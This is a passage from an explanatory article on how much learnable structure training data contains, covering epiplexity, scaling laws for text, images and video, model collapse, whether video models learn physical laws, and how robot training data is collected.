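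Bialek and colleagues illustrated the three cases with simulated chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring magnets influenced each other with a fixed strength, and the predictive information stayed constant. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 magnets, and the predictive information grew logarithmically. In the third, distant magnets also influenced each other, and it grew as a power law. The total entropy rose in a nearly straight line in all three chains, so measuring it alone would not have distinguished them.

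In the second and third cases, the amount of structure to learn grows without limit, but each additional piece of data adds less. Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language belongs to the third case, and pointed to evidence that simple physical systems can too. Scaling laws for text are consistent with this kind of growth. If the part of the loss due to limited data falls as $D^{-\beta}$, then the total learned from $D$ tokens grows as $D^{1-\beta}$.

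But predictive information, like Solomonoff's bound, assumes unlimited computing power. Suppose someone encrypts a film with a short key. An ideal observer could try every key and recover the film, so in theory the encrypted file still contains almost all of the film's structure, but no real model could learn anything from it.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity as a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get out of data. The name is short for "epistemic complexity". They consider all programs $P$ that can assign a probability to the data $X$, and generate samples like it, within a time limit $T$. From these they choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

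$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. For the best program, the two terms have separate names:

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the structure that the learner can find within the time limit. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, everything that still looks random to the learner.

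A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own extra length. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a program that assumes a fair coin needs a million bits to encode a million flips. Stating the bias accurately adds about 10 bits to the program and reduces the data to about 469,000 bits. The epiplexity is therefore those 10 bits plus the length of a short fixed program, and the 469,000 bits are time-bounded entropy.

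The time limit makes the biggest difference for data that only looks random. A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit key into a billion bits that no practical test can distinguish from coin flips. The output's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner with a realistic time limit, its time-bounded entropy is close to the full billion bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. Encrypted footage from every camera in the world would be useless for training for the same reason.

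The evidence that natural data contains a lot of structure comes from experiments, and theory doesn't show how much it contains. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure encryption is possible, some data has an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its size. But the proof doesn't produce an example of such data, and logarithmic growth is much slower than the growth they estimate for text and images.

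### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. They estimate how much information training has added to the network. The network's size would be a misleading measure, because a huge network trained for only a few minutes contains mostly the random numbers it started with.

The simpler of their two methods needs only the record of an ordinary training run. Just before the model trains on each batch of data $Z_i$, one records its loss on that batch and subtracts the loss that the finished model would have. Adding up the differences gives

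$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right),$$

where $P_i$ is the model after $i$ steps and $P_M$ is the finished model. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

For coin flips, the loss curve is flat from the start, so the area is almost zero. For a sequence like 010101, the loss drops at once and stays low, so the area is also small. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

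The second method trains a "student" model on data that a "teacher" model generates, and counts the bits needed to steer the student towards the teacher at each step. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the first method, but it yields an actual program with a known length and running time. The first method isn't rigorous, and its estimates are usually several times larger. The two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order by how much structure they have.

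Both methods depend on how well the network learns. An inefficient network takes longer to reduce its loss, which can make the area larger for the same data. Finzi and colleagues limit this problem by tuning the size of the model, the amount of training and the learning rate to get the shortest total description. But they use only transformers, the standard design for language models, so a high estimate can still result partly from the data being hard for transformers to learn.

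### Structure from an eight-bit rule

Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on cellular automata, very simple systems whose laws are completely known. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new value to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits can specify any of the 256 rules.

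The researchers gave language models a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later:

| Rule | Behaviour | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Loss drops quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Patterns move and collide | Loss keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

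The three programs are almost identical in length, so Kolmogorov complexity can't explain why only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

A second experiment used 64 steps of rule 54. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others first wrote out the row after every fourth step. With little compute, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning more kinds of moving pattern and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the models that worked in stages suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably found the underlying rule and no longer needed to know about the patterns.

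This helps reconcile Tegmark's argument with the fact that people keep learning new things about the world. With enough computing power, a short set of laws might replace everything in biology and meteorology textbooks. Finzi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the computation would be far beyond any physical observer. A real learner has to learn about cells and thunderstorms, just as the smaller models had to learn about moving patterns. So there can be much more structure to learn than the laws themselves contain.

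### Text, chess, images and video

Finzi and colleagues compared three large datasets. They used 5 billion tokens of each, models with up to 160 million parameters, and $6\times10^{18}$ FLOP. OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, had the most epiplexity. Games from the chess site Lichess came second, and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images, came last. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random. Epiplexity was also a small share of the total information in the text and chess games.

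The test was a hard one for images. The model had to predict the exact brightness of every pixel in a 32-by-32 greyscale picture, row by row, from 256 possible values. Most of the information in such a picture is slight variation in brightness unrelated to what it shows. The pictures in CIFAR-5M are also synthetic images from a generative model, not photographs.

Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws instead of new training runs to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. Language again had the most epiplexity and images the least.

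The calculation is simple if compute is unlimited. Write the part of the loss due to limited data as $(D_0/D)^\beta$, where $D_0$ is a constant. The area above the final loss is then

$$S_\infty=\int_0^D\left[\left(\frac{D_0}{u}\right)^\beta-\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^\beta\right]du=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}.$$

Putting in the constants that Finzi and colleagues list gives these results:

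| Data | $\beta$ | Structure in a trillion tokens | Increase from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 11 gigabytes | 5.2-fold |
| Images as codes, 32×32 | 0.560 | 1.7 gigabytes | 2.8-fold |
| Images as codes, 16×16 | 0.441 | 1.7 gigabytes | 3.6-fold |
| Video as codes | 0.718 | 0.9 gigabytes | 1.9-fold |
| Images as pixels, 32×32 | 0.399 | 0.6 gigabytes | 4.0-fold |
| Images as pixels, 16×16 | 0.820 | 0.4 gigabytes | 1.5-fold |
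| Images as pixels, 8×8 | 0.566 | 0.2 gigabytes | 2.7-fold |

The constants for text come from Hoffmann and colleagues. With the refitted value of 0.3658 from Besiroglu and colleagues, ten times as much text contains 4.3 times as much structure, so the increase is between four- and fivefold. Doubling the structure takes about three times as much text, but about twelve times as much video. If the formula held that far, matching the structure in one trillion tokens of text would take nearly 7,000 trillion tokens of video.

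Going from 15 to 300 trillion tokens of text would lower the loss by only 1 to 3%, but by the formula it would increase the structure seven- to ninefold. Both can be true because loss is an average over predictions. After 15 trillion tokens, a model has learned the common patterns, and most of what is left concerns things that rarely come up. A fact about an obscure mineral takes as many bits to store as a fact about water, but it helps with far fewer predictions.

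These figures are rough, especially for images and video. The estimate for images depends heavily on how software turns them into tokens. For 16 by 16 images, using codes instead of pixels raises the estimate about fourfold, probably because the codes leave out fine detail, so the model learns mostly what the picture shows. A trillion tokens covers sixteen times as many pictures at 8 by 8 pixels as at 32 by 32, so the rows don't compare equal numbers of pictures.

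The exponents look unreliable. For pixels, $\beta$ rises from 0.57 to 0.82 and then falls to 0.40 as the resolution increases. Nothing obvious about pictures would explain this, so the fits are probably imprecise, and small errors in an exponent produce large errors when the laws are extrapolated a thousandfold. The laws for images and video date from 2020, and Finzi and colleagues had to convert them because the original experiments counted parameters differently. Training with limited compute would also extract less structure than the table shows.

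The estimates apply to models that predict every token, an approach LeCun rejects for video. A model that ignored unpredictable detail might find structure in video that these models miss.

### Whether more structure makes a model more capable

Finzi and colleagues have some evidence that epiplexity is related to capability. They trained models on the same chess games in two orders, with either the moves or the final position first. Getting from the moves to the position is straightforward, but a model that sees the final position first has to work out how the game could have led there. Putting the position first gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity.

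Both versions were then trained on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. They did about equally well at solving chess puzzles, but the one trained on positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

A method called ADO favours the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. In an earlier, larger experiment, with models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens, ADO improved results on a set of seven tests. Finzi and colleagues calculated that it had also raised epiplexity.

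These are only two cases, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not it is useful for a given task. Video may contain less structure than text and still contain something a robot needs that text lacks. Only tests of models trained on video can show whether it does.

### Learning without new observations

Rule 54 produced plenty of structure from an eight-bit rule and random starting rows, without any data from the outside world. Similarly, AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters.

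Classical information theory seems to rule this out, because a theorem called the data processing inequality states that processing data can never add information about where the data came from. A player with unlimited computing power would indeed have little to learn. A short program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but it would take impossibly long. AlphaZero's networks contain shortcuts that make good moves possible within seconds, and finding those shortcuts took an enormous amount of computation.

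A model can learn methods that were not used to produce its training data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, then hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. The program that made the data only had to apply the rule, but the model also had to work out the hidden cells to predict the result, and its epiplexity rose with the number of cells hidden. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a remark by Sutskever about murder mysteries. A reader has to solve the case to predict the murderer's name, even though the author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues.

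They conclude that developers who generate synthetic data should use processes that are easy to run but hard to reverse. Such data can teach a model the consequences of known rules, but not facts that those rules don't determine, such as how many fish live in a particular lake.

Synthetic data can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse from one generation to the next, with rare content disappearing first, which the researchers called model collapse.

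A simple example shows why it happens. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 100 measurements, then generates 100 new heights for the next model to learn from. Each generation adds its own random error to those it inherits. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of heights and stays fixed, the variance of the estimate after $g$ generations is

$$g\,\frac{\sigma^2}{100}.$$

After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times what it was after the first. If each model also estimates the variance from its sample, the generated heights tend to become more alike, so very tall and very short people disappear from the data.

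Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They found that models didn't collapse when each generation trained on the original data together with all the synthetic data so far. In the height example, the batch that generation $k$ adds is then only a $k$-th of the total, and the variance becomes

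$$\frac{\sigma^2}{100}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{g^2}\right),$$

which never exceeds 1.65 times its value after the first generation.

Keeping the original measurements prevents collapse, but the estimate never gets better than it was after the first generation, because the generated heights contain no new information about real people. For synthetic data to improve a model, something other than the model has to separate good examples from bad ones. In chess, the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, software can check a proof. Checking the predicted properties of a chemical compound that nobody has made requires an accurate simulation or an experiment.

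## What models gain from images and video

Images and video offer the best test so far of whether data from the physical world can take over when text runs out, because developers already have so much of them. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can, describing high-quality text as nearly exhausted and the visual world as "an endless stream of signal". The team trained models on text and visual data to measure what each contributes.

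### How much visual data a model can use

Many models that handle pictures start out as finished language models, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the pictures. Tong and colleagues trained a model from scratch on text, video, captioned pictures and video labelled with the camera's movements. For text, the model predicted the next token. For pictures, it used diffusion, in which the training program adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it. In most experiments, an existing network called SigLIP 2, trained on captioned pictures, first converted each picture or video frame into codes, which the model used instead of pixels. The training in those experiments was therefore not entirely from scratch, and the data totals leave out what SigLIP 2 was trained on.

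To find the best use of compute, the team trained models of several sizes with the same number of FLOP, so that larger models saw fewer tokens. They noted which size reached the lowest loss, then repeated this with bigger budgets. The best number of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ grew with compute $C$ as

$$N\propto C^{a},\qquad D\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1.$$

In dense models, which use the same parameters for every token of a given kind, $b$ was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. A hundredfold increase in compute would then require about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much visual data.

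This is awkward for a model that has to learn both, since it can have only one size. For a given size, the best amount of data grows as $N^{b/a}$. The exponent $b/a$ is about 1.13 for language and 1.70 for vision, so the ratio of visual data to text should grow as

$$N^{1.70-1.13}=N^{0.57}.$$

From 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, that is a 14-fold increase. At a trillion parameters the increase reaches 51-fold, and the developer must either train the model on too little visual data or use far more compute than the text requires.

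The gap is smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. In these models, $b$ was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the ratio would grow about fivefold by 100 billion active parameters and tenfold by a trillion. But the gap narrows mainly because these models need more text, so it doesn't help a developer who is running out of text.

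If these exponents are right, then as models get larger, their use of visual data could grow even faster than their use of text. But the evidence comes from small models. The team compared the two kinds of data using at most about $10^{21}$ FLOP, 1/500,000 of what Grok 4 used.

Seven months later, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found no such gap. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, trained on text, pictures and audio, and fitted an extended Chinchilla law to each. In the Chinchilla law, the best split of compute depends only on how quickly the loss falls with model size ($\alpha$) and with data ($\beta$):

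$$b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Both exponents were 0.34 for text. For pictures they were 0.50 and 0.51, so the loss fell faster, but $b$ still came out at 0.50 in both cases. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, got different numbers again:

| Study | $b$ for text | $b$ for visual data | What the visual loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | Removing noise from coded pictures |
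| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | Removing noise from coded pictures |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | Predicting picture tokens and captions |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Predicting the words that accompany pictures |

The teams measured different skills, as the last column shows, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Results differed by skill even within one study. Khandelwal and colleagues split their visual loss in two and found that text helped models describe pictures but hindered them in generating pictures.

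The teams also counted parameters differently. Khandelwal and colleagues included inactive experts and embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. By a rough calculation from their vocabulary sizes, embeddings make up nearly half of the parameters in their smallest model but only about an eighth in their largest. Counting embeddings overstates the small models' effective size, which can shift the exponents.

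The exponents also depend on the fitting method. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by three members of the team behind the last row of the table, fitted one set of training runs in two ways and got values of $b$ for text of 0.35 and 0.42. That difference is more than half as large as the gap between language and vision in the dense models. The 51-fold figure is very sensitive to such errors. If the exponent for vision were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the ratio would grow 13-fold instead of 51-fold.

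All these teams measured their visual loss on still pictures, so none of the exponents says how much video a model could use.

Developers also seem to need fresh pictures more than fresh text. Khandelwal and colleagues trained models on the same 5 billion picture tokens up to five times. In their fitted law, the second pass is worth 63% of the first, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. Repeating the pictures can never make them worth more than twice the original set, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues put the limit for text at about 16 times. Part of the difference may come from the picture models' mixture-of-experts design, which tends to overfit sooner. Epoch AI's high estimate of the data available by 2030 assumed ten passes, but under this law ten passes over pictures would be worth only about twice as much as one.

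### Whether pictures improve language

Developers who run out of text could also train language models on images and video, but in one experiment this did little to improve the models' predictions of text. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models also trained on 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding unlabelled video slightly improved predictions of web text, while adding captioned pictures made them worse. On a second collection, which was less like the training text, all the models trained on mixtures did slightly worse than the text-only model. The team suspects the cause is the wording of the captions, which differs from that of ordinary web pages, rather than the pictures themselves.

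The scaling experiments measured perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$ nats. With $10^{21}$ FLOP, the dense model trained on pictures and text had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, and the text-only model had 13.6. For mixture-of-experts models, perplexity was 12.3 with pictures and 12.0 without. Both differences are a little over 0.02 nats, in opposite directions, so the effect of pictures on language is close to zero.

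Other teams found that adding multimodal data can make a model worse at predicting text. Under the law from Khandelwal and colleagues, adding 100 billion picture tokens to a trillion tokens of text raises the text loss as much as removing about 50 billion tokens of text. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu and colleagues estimated how much more compute a model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model. When multimodal data added 10% to the number of tokens, the model needed 4.7% more compute, and when it added 30%, the model needed 16.9% more. Compute rose by a smaller percentage than tokens in both cases, so the multimodal data partly substituted for text.

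Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured how well data with pictures substitutes for plain text. For learning text, a token from a captioned picture was worth 0.44 text tokens, and one from a web page with pictures was worth 0.77. They also found a separate penalty that grew with the share of captions in the training mix. When they trained on captions alone, the model's ability with text collapsed.

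But captions and illustrated web pages contain words, and those words could account for the whole benefit. *More Than Seeing* describes the cleanest test of this. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models, at six sizes from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of pictures with accompanying text. One model in each pair received the pictures, while the other received the same words in the same order, with a blank filler in place of each piece of a picture.

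The pictures made no noticeable difference to the loss on ordinary text. At matched model sizes and amounts of compute, the loss with and without pictures never differed by more than about 0.13%, and the average difference was almost exactly zero, so whatever these image-text examples taught the models about ordinary text came from the words. As expected, the pictures did help the models predict the words next to them. Without pictures, the loss on those words was 3.6% higher at the smallest amount of compute and 8.1% higher at the largest.

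The average score on 15 language tests was also nearly the same with and without pictures. Models trained on pictures did somewhat better in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning. It's hard to see how pictures would improve coding, so some of these differences may be noise.

The evidence is more convincing for spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues asked the models questions about things described only in words, such as a route or a pile of blocks. The largest model trained with pictures scored 44.3%, and its counterpart trained without them scored 39.9%. On Blocksworld, a task that involves planning how to rearrange stacked blocks within set rules, they scored 27.6% and 21.0%. Over the course of training, the advantage was steadiest in planning, navigation and keeping track of where things were. It was small and unsteady in physical common sense, although pictures might have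 been expected to help most there. In that area, models improved with size whether or not they had seen pictures.

The advantage also varied with model size. It was 3.6 percentage points at 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 at 590 million and 4.4 at 3 billion. Part of this variation could be chance, because there was only one pair of models at each size. But if the result holds up, pictures can improve a skill that shows up in text without lowering the average loss on text, so a developer who looked only at the loss would miss the improvement.

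### What visual tasks gain from text and ordinary video

Visual tasks benefit more clearly from other kinds of data. Tong and colleagues trained a model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. Models trained on only 20 billion of those tokens, plus 80 billion tokens of either plain text, captioned pictures or unlabelled video, answered such questions better.

The researchers got a similar result for navigation. The model received four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicted what the camera would show next. To test it, the researchers used its predictions to plan a route to a place shown in a picture. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data plus 50 billion tokens of ordinary video led to lower errors than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. With a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, the model did about as well with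 1% navigation data as with larger shares. For this task at least, general video can replace most of the specialised recordings, which are harder to get.

Knowledge from text can also reduce the amount of visual data a model needs. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to caption pictures. To reach the same loss, a model that started from scratch needed more than ten times as many captioned pictures as one that started from an already trained language model. They also found that enlarging the part of the model that processes pictures soon stopped helping unless they enlarged the language model as well.

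Liew and colleagues found that a text token was worth only 0.013 caption tokens towards learning captions, which seems to contradict this. But text is so much more plentiful than captions that it can contribute a lot even at this low rate. If the rate held at larger scales, a language model trained on a trillion text tokens would start with the equivalent of 13 billion caption tokens.

### Whether models learn the laws behind what they see

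A model that had learned the laws of motion from video could apply them to situations that nobody had filmed, which would make each hour of footage far more useful. Researchers disagree about whether current video generators do this. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits them with "impressive implicit learning of physical principles", citing Google's Veo 3, which can generate a basketball bouncing down a staircase with believable gravity and bounces. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the models have learned patterns that usually accompany physical laws, such as that things fall and liquids flow, but are not constrained by the laws themselves.

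A realistic video of a basketball on a staircase doesn't show whether the model has learned physics, because the model may have seen many similar videos. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that the user's request can also reveal what should happen. If someone asks for a video of an apple falling from a tree, the apple may fall because the model has learned something about gravity or because the user asked for a falling apple.

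Tests of physical realism have limits as well. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video one point for each of five laws that it doesn't visibly break:

- Objects don't start moving without a force.
- Solid objects keep their shape and mass.
- Liquids flow naturally.
- Objects don't pass through each other.
- Objects don't float.

The list is based on common mistakes, so it is useful for catching them. But a video of a ball falling with half the correct acceleration might still get full marks.

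Simulations allow a stricter test, because researchers know the physical laws and can choose what to leave out of the training data. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated moving objects. The generators predicted motion well under conditions like those in training but failed under other conditions. Commercial video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, but better-looking videos don't show that this weakness has gone.

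Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model can predict motion perfectly without learning the law behind it. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newtonian gravity and encoded the planets' positions as sequences of tokens, with no images. They then trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict the next position in 10 million of these sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

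Next, they trained the same model a little further to give the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers, and repeated this for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and all five were nonsense. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

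The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. Its mass shows up mainly in how far it moves its sun. Jupiter moves our Sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but the tokens recorded positions only in steps of about 0.014 times that distance. Even a model that knew Newton's law might not have been able to work out the force from such data. Such a model should still have found that the force weakens with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas had that pattern.

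Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their models nearly always chose legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but exactly the right set of legal moves. It had learned as much about the board as its original task required. The smaller models that Finzi and colleagues trained on rule 54 may have done the same when they learned its moving patterns instead of the rule.

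The orbits did contain Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Lemos and others, who recovered it from orbits with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. But an ordinary model that already predicts orbits almost perfectly gets little correction from more of them. To learn the law, it might have to train on other tasks that can't be solved without it, or act on the world and observe the result. *World Models* leaves open whether a model can ever learn enough from watching video without acting on the world.

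### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as an alternative to predicting every pixel. A JEPA model predicts a summary of the missing part of a video and learns what to include in it. In a film of a ball rolling across a lawn, the summary can include the ball's path and leave out the position of each blade of grass.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest version from LeCun's time at Meta. Training hides parts of a video and works with three networks. An encoder $E$ turns the visible part $x$ into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor $P$ uses this to guess the representation of the hidden parts, whose positions are marked by $\Delta$. A second encoder $\bar E$ sees the whole video $y$ and provides the right answer. Training reduces the difference

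$$\left\|P(\Delta,E(x))-\bar E(y)\right\|_1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute errors over the hidden parts.

If the encoders gave every video the same representation, the predictor would always be right, but the model would learn nothing. To prevent this, $\bar E$ is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of $E$, and training never adjusts it directly to make the prediction easier.

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. It correctly identified the action in 77.3% of clips in a test that depends on recognising motion. In another test, it had to predict from video what people in kitchens would do next. The right action was among its five guesses about 40% of the time, 44% better than the previous best model. When connected to a language model, it also answered questions about videos well, although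 its encoder had learned without any text.

More video helped surprisingly little. Assran and colleagues measured the average accuracy on six recognition tests as they improved the training step by step:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From 2 million to 22 million videos | 1.0 |
| From 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| Nearly three times as many training steps | 0.8 |
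| Longer clips with higher resolution | 0.7 |

The final average was 88.2%, which leaves limited room for improvement, so a one-point gain matters more than it may seem. The comparison of datasets used the same number of training steps for both, so it measures the value of more varied video rather than more training.

Choosing video carefully helped more than adding more of it. In a separate experiment, filtering a large collection of YouTube videos raised the average score across six tests by 1.4 points. But the filter selected scenes that resembled the training sets of several standard tests, including three of those six. Some of the gain therefore probably came from this resemblance and might not carry over to other tasks.

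Tong and colleagues more recently tested whether models should work with pixels. They compared raw pixels with SigLIP 2's codes, which mostly capture what a picture shows, and with compressed codes designed to reproduce its appearance. SigLIP 2's codes worked best both for answering questions about pictures and for generating pictures that matched a description. Raw pixels were clearly worse for generating pictures but not far behind for answering questions, and the team thinks pixels may do better with more compute. The results support LeCun's view that the choice of representation matters, but they don't support JEPA in particular, because SigLIP 2 learned its codes from captions.

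A model can have a good representation without having learned a physical law. In recognition tests, V-JEPA 2 could tell actions apart and often predict what people would do next, but a model could do both with the kind of shortcuts that Vafa's team found. Planning is a harder test. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version of V-JEPA 2 could control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data.

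### Sixty-one hours with one child

At the other extreme, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on only 61 hours of video from a camera on a young child's head, together with what people around the child were saying (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, 2024). That is about 0.4% of the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's calculation. The model learned which words tended to go with which scenes, and could then match everyday words such as "ball" with pictures of the right objects.

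Small amounts of sensory data can therefore teach a model useful things, at least when the data comes with words. The study covered the names of visible objects, not grammar or how the objects move. The recordings also had an advantage over footage from a street camera, because adults often name a thing while a child is looking at it.

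## Producing new data with robots, instruments and experiments

V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of ordinary video, but it could control a robot arm only after its developers also trained it on up to 62 hours of robot recordings. These recordings included the arm's movements, which let the model connect an action with its result. The internet has very few recordings like that, so developers have to make them.

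A kitchen is full of information about how to pour tea, but that information becomes data only when someone pours the tea while an instrument records it, decides which recordings to keep and pays to store them.

### What each way of recording leaves out

Robot developers rely mainly on five methods:

| Method | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images and the position of every motor | Usually touch, and the speed of natural movement |
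| Hand-held grippers | Images and the path of the gripper | The joints and motors of a robot |
| Cameras worn on the body | People's hands at work in many places | Forces, touch and motor commands |
| Simulation | Everything in the simulated world | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Deployed machines | Real work, including mistakes | Tasks the machine can't do yet |

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control, and a model later learns to imitate the movements. The newsletter Construction Physics notes that this data fits the robot exactly, but every hour of it takes a robot and a person, and only a fraction is useful. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, says that operators move slowly and awkwardly because they see the robot's movements with a delay and can't feel what it is touching.

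People can collect data without a robot by using a hand-held device shaped like a robot's gripper, with a camera attached. Software works out the device's path from the images. This makes it easy to record in many different places, though the tracking can fail where surfaces have little texture. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2024 study discussed below, about 90% of the recordings were usable.

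Recording people with wearable cameras is cheaper still. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free, with cleaners who wore cameras under the brims of their caps. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms. But O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that such video doesn't capture joint forces, touch or the limits of any particular robot's motors.

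Developers can add more sensors. The *Xperience-10M* dataset, for example, includes six video streams, sound, depth, and hand and body movements. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the fingers matter by training one model only on people's wrist movements. With that model, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. The best model also learned from the finger joints, which software estimated from video.

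Simulation is fast and can provide any measurement a developer wants. The robot maker Figure taught its humanoid to walk by letting a virtual copy try millions of times. Skild, another robotics company, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers had sawn its legs in half. Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. Goldberg (2025) explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically uneven surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

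Some researchers try to overcome these errors by varying the simulated environments. Understanding AI reports that a team at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated demonstrations in 94,200 virtual environments. A real robot trained on them could put an apple on a plate. The team didn't attempt tasks with cloth, food or liquids, which simulators reproduce less accurately.

Deployed machines produce data while doing paid work, and they don't need a simulator. But according to Construction Physics, they tend to repeat one task under nearly identical conditions. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Understanding AI that there is also a "chicken-and-egg problem", since a robot has to be useful before anyone will deploy it.

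### The gap between robot data and text

Robot datasets have grown quickly since 2025, but the largest are hard to check. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperation dataset, which covers 195 tasks. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used recordings from nine types of robot, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) combined robot data with a much larger set from hand-held grippers. Two of the biggest figures come from Generalist AI and Dyna Robotics (2026), which were promoting their own products. O'Shei's figure for the chip maker Nvidia comes from a social media post by the company.

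| Dataset | Hours | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,500 | Teleoperated robots |
| Xiaomi, robot data | 7,200 | Xiaomi's own robots, mostly in homes |
| LingBot-VLA | 20,000 | Robots with two arms |
| Xiaomi, gripper data | Over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Head cameras on factory workers |
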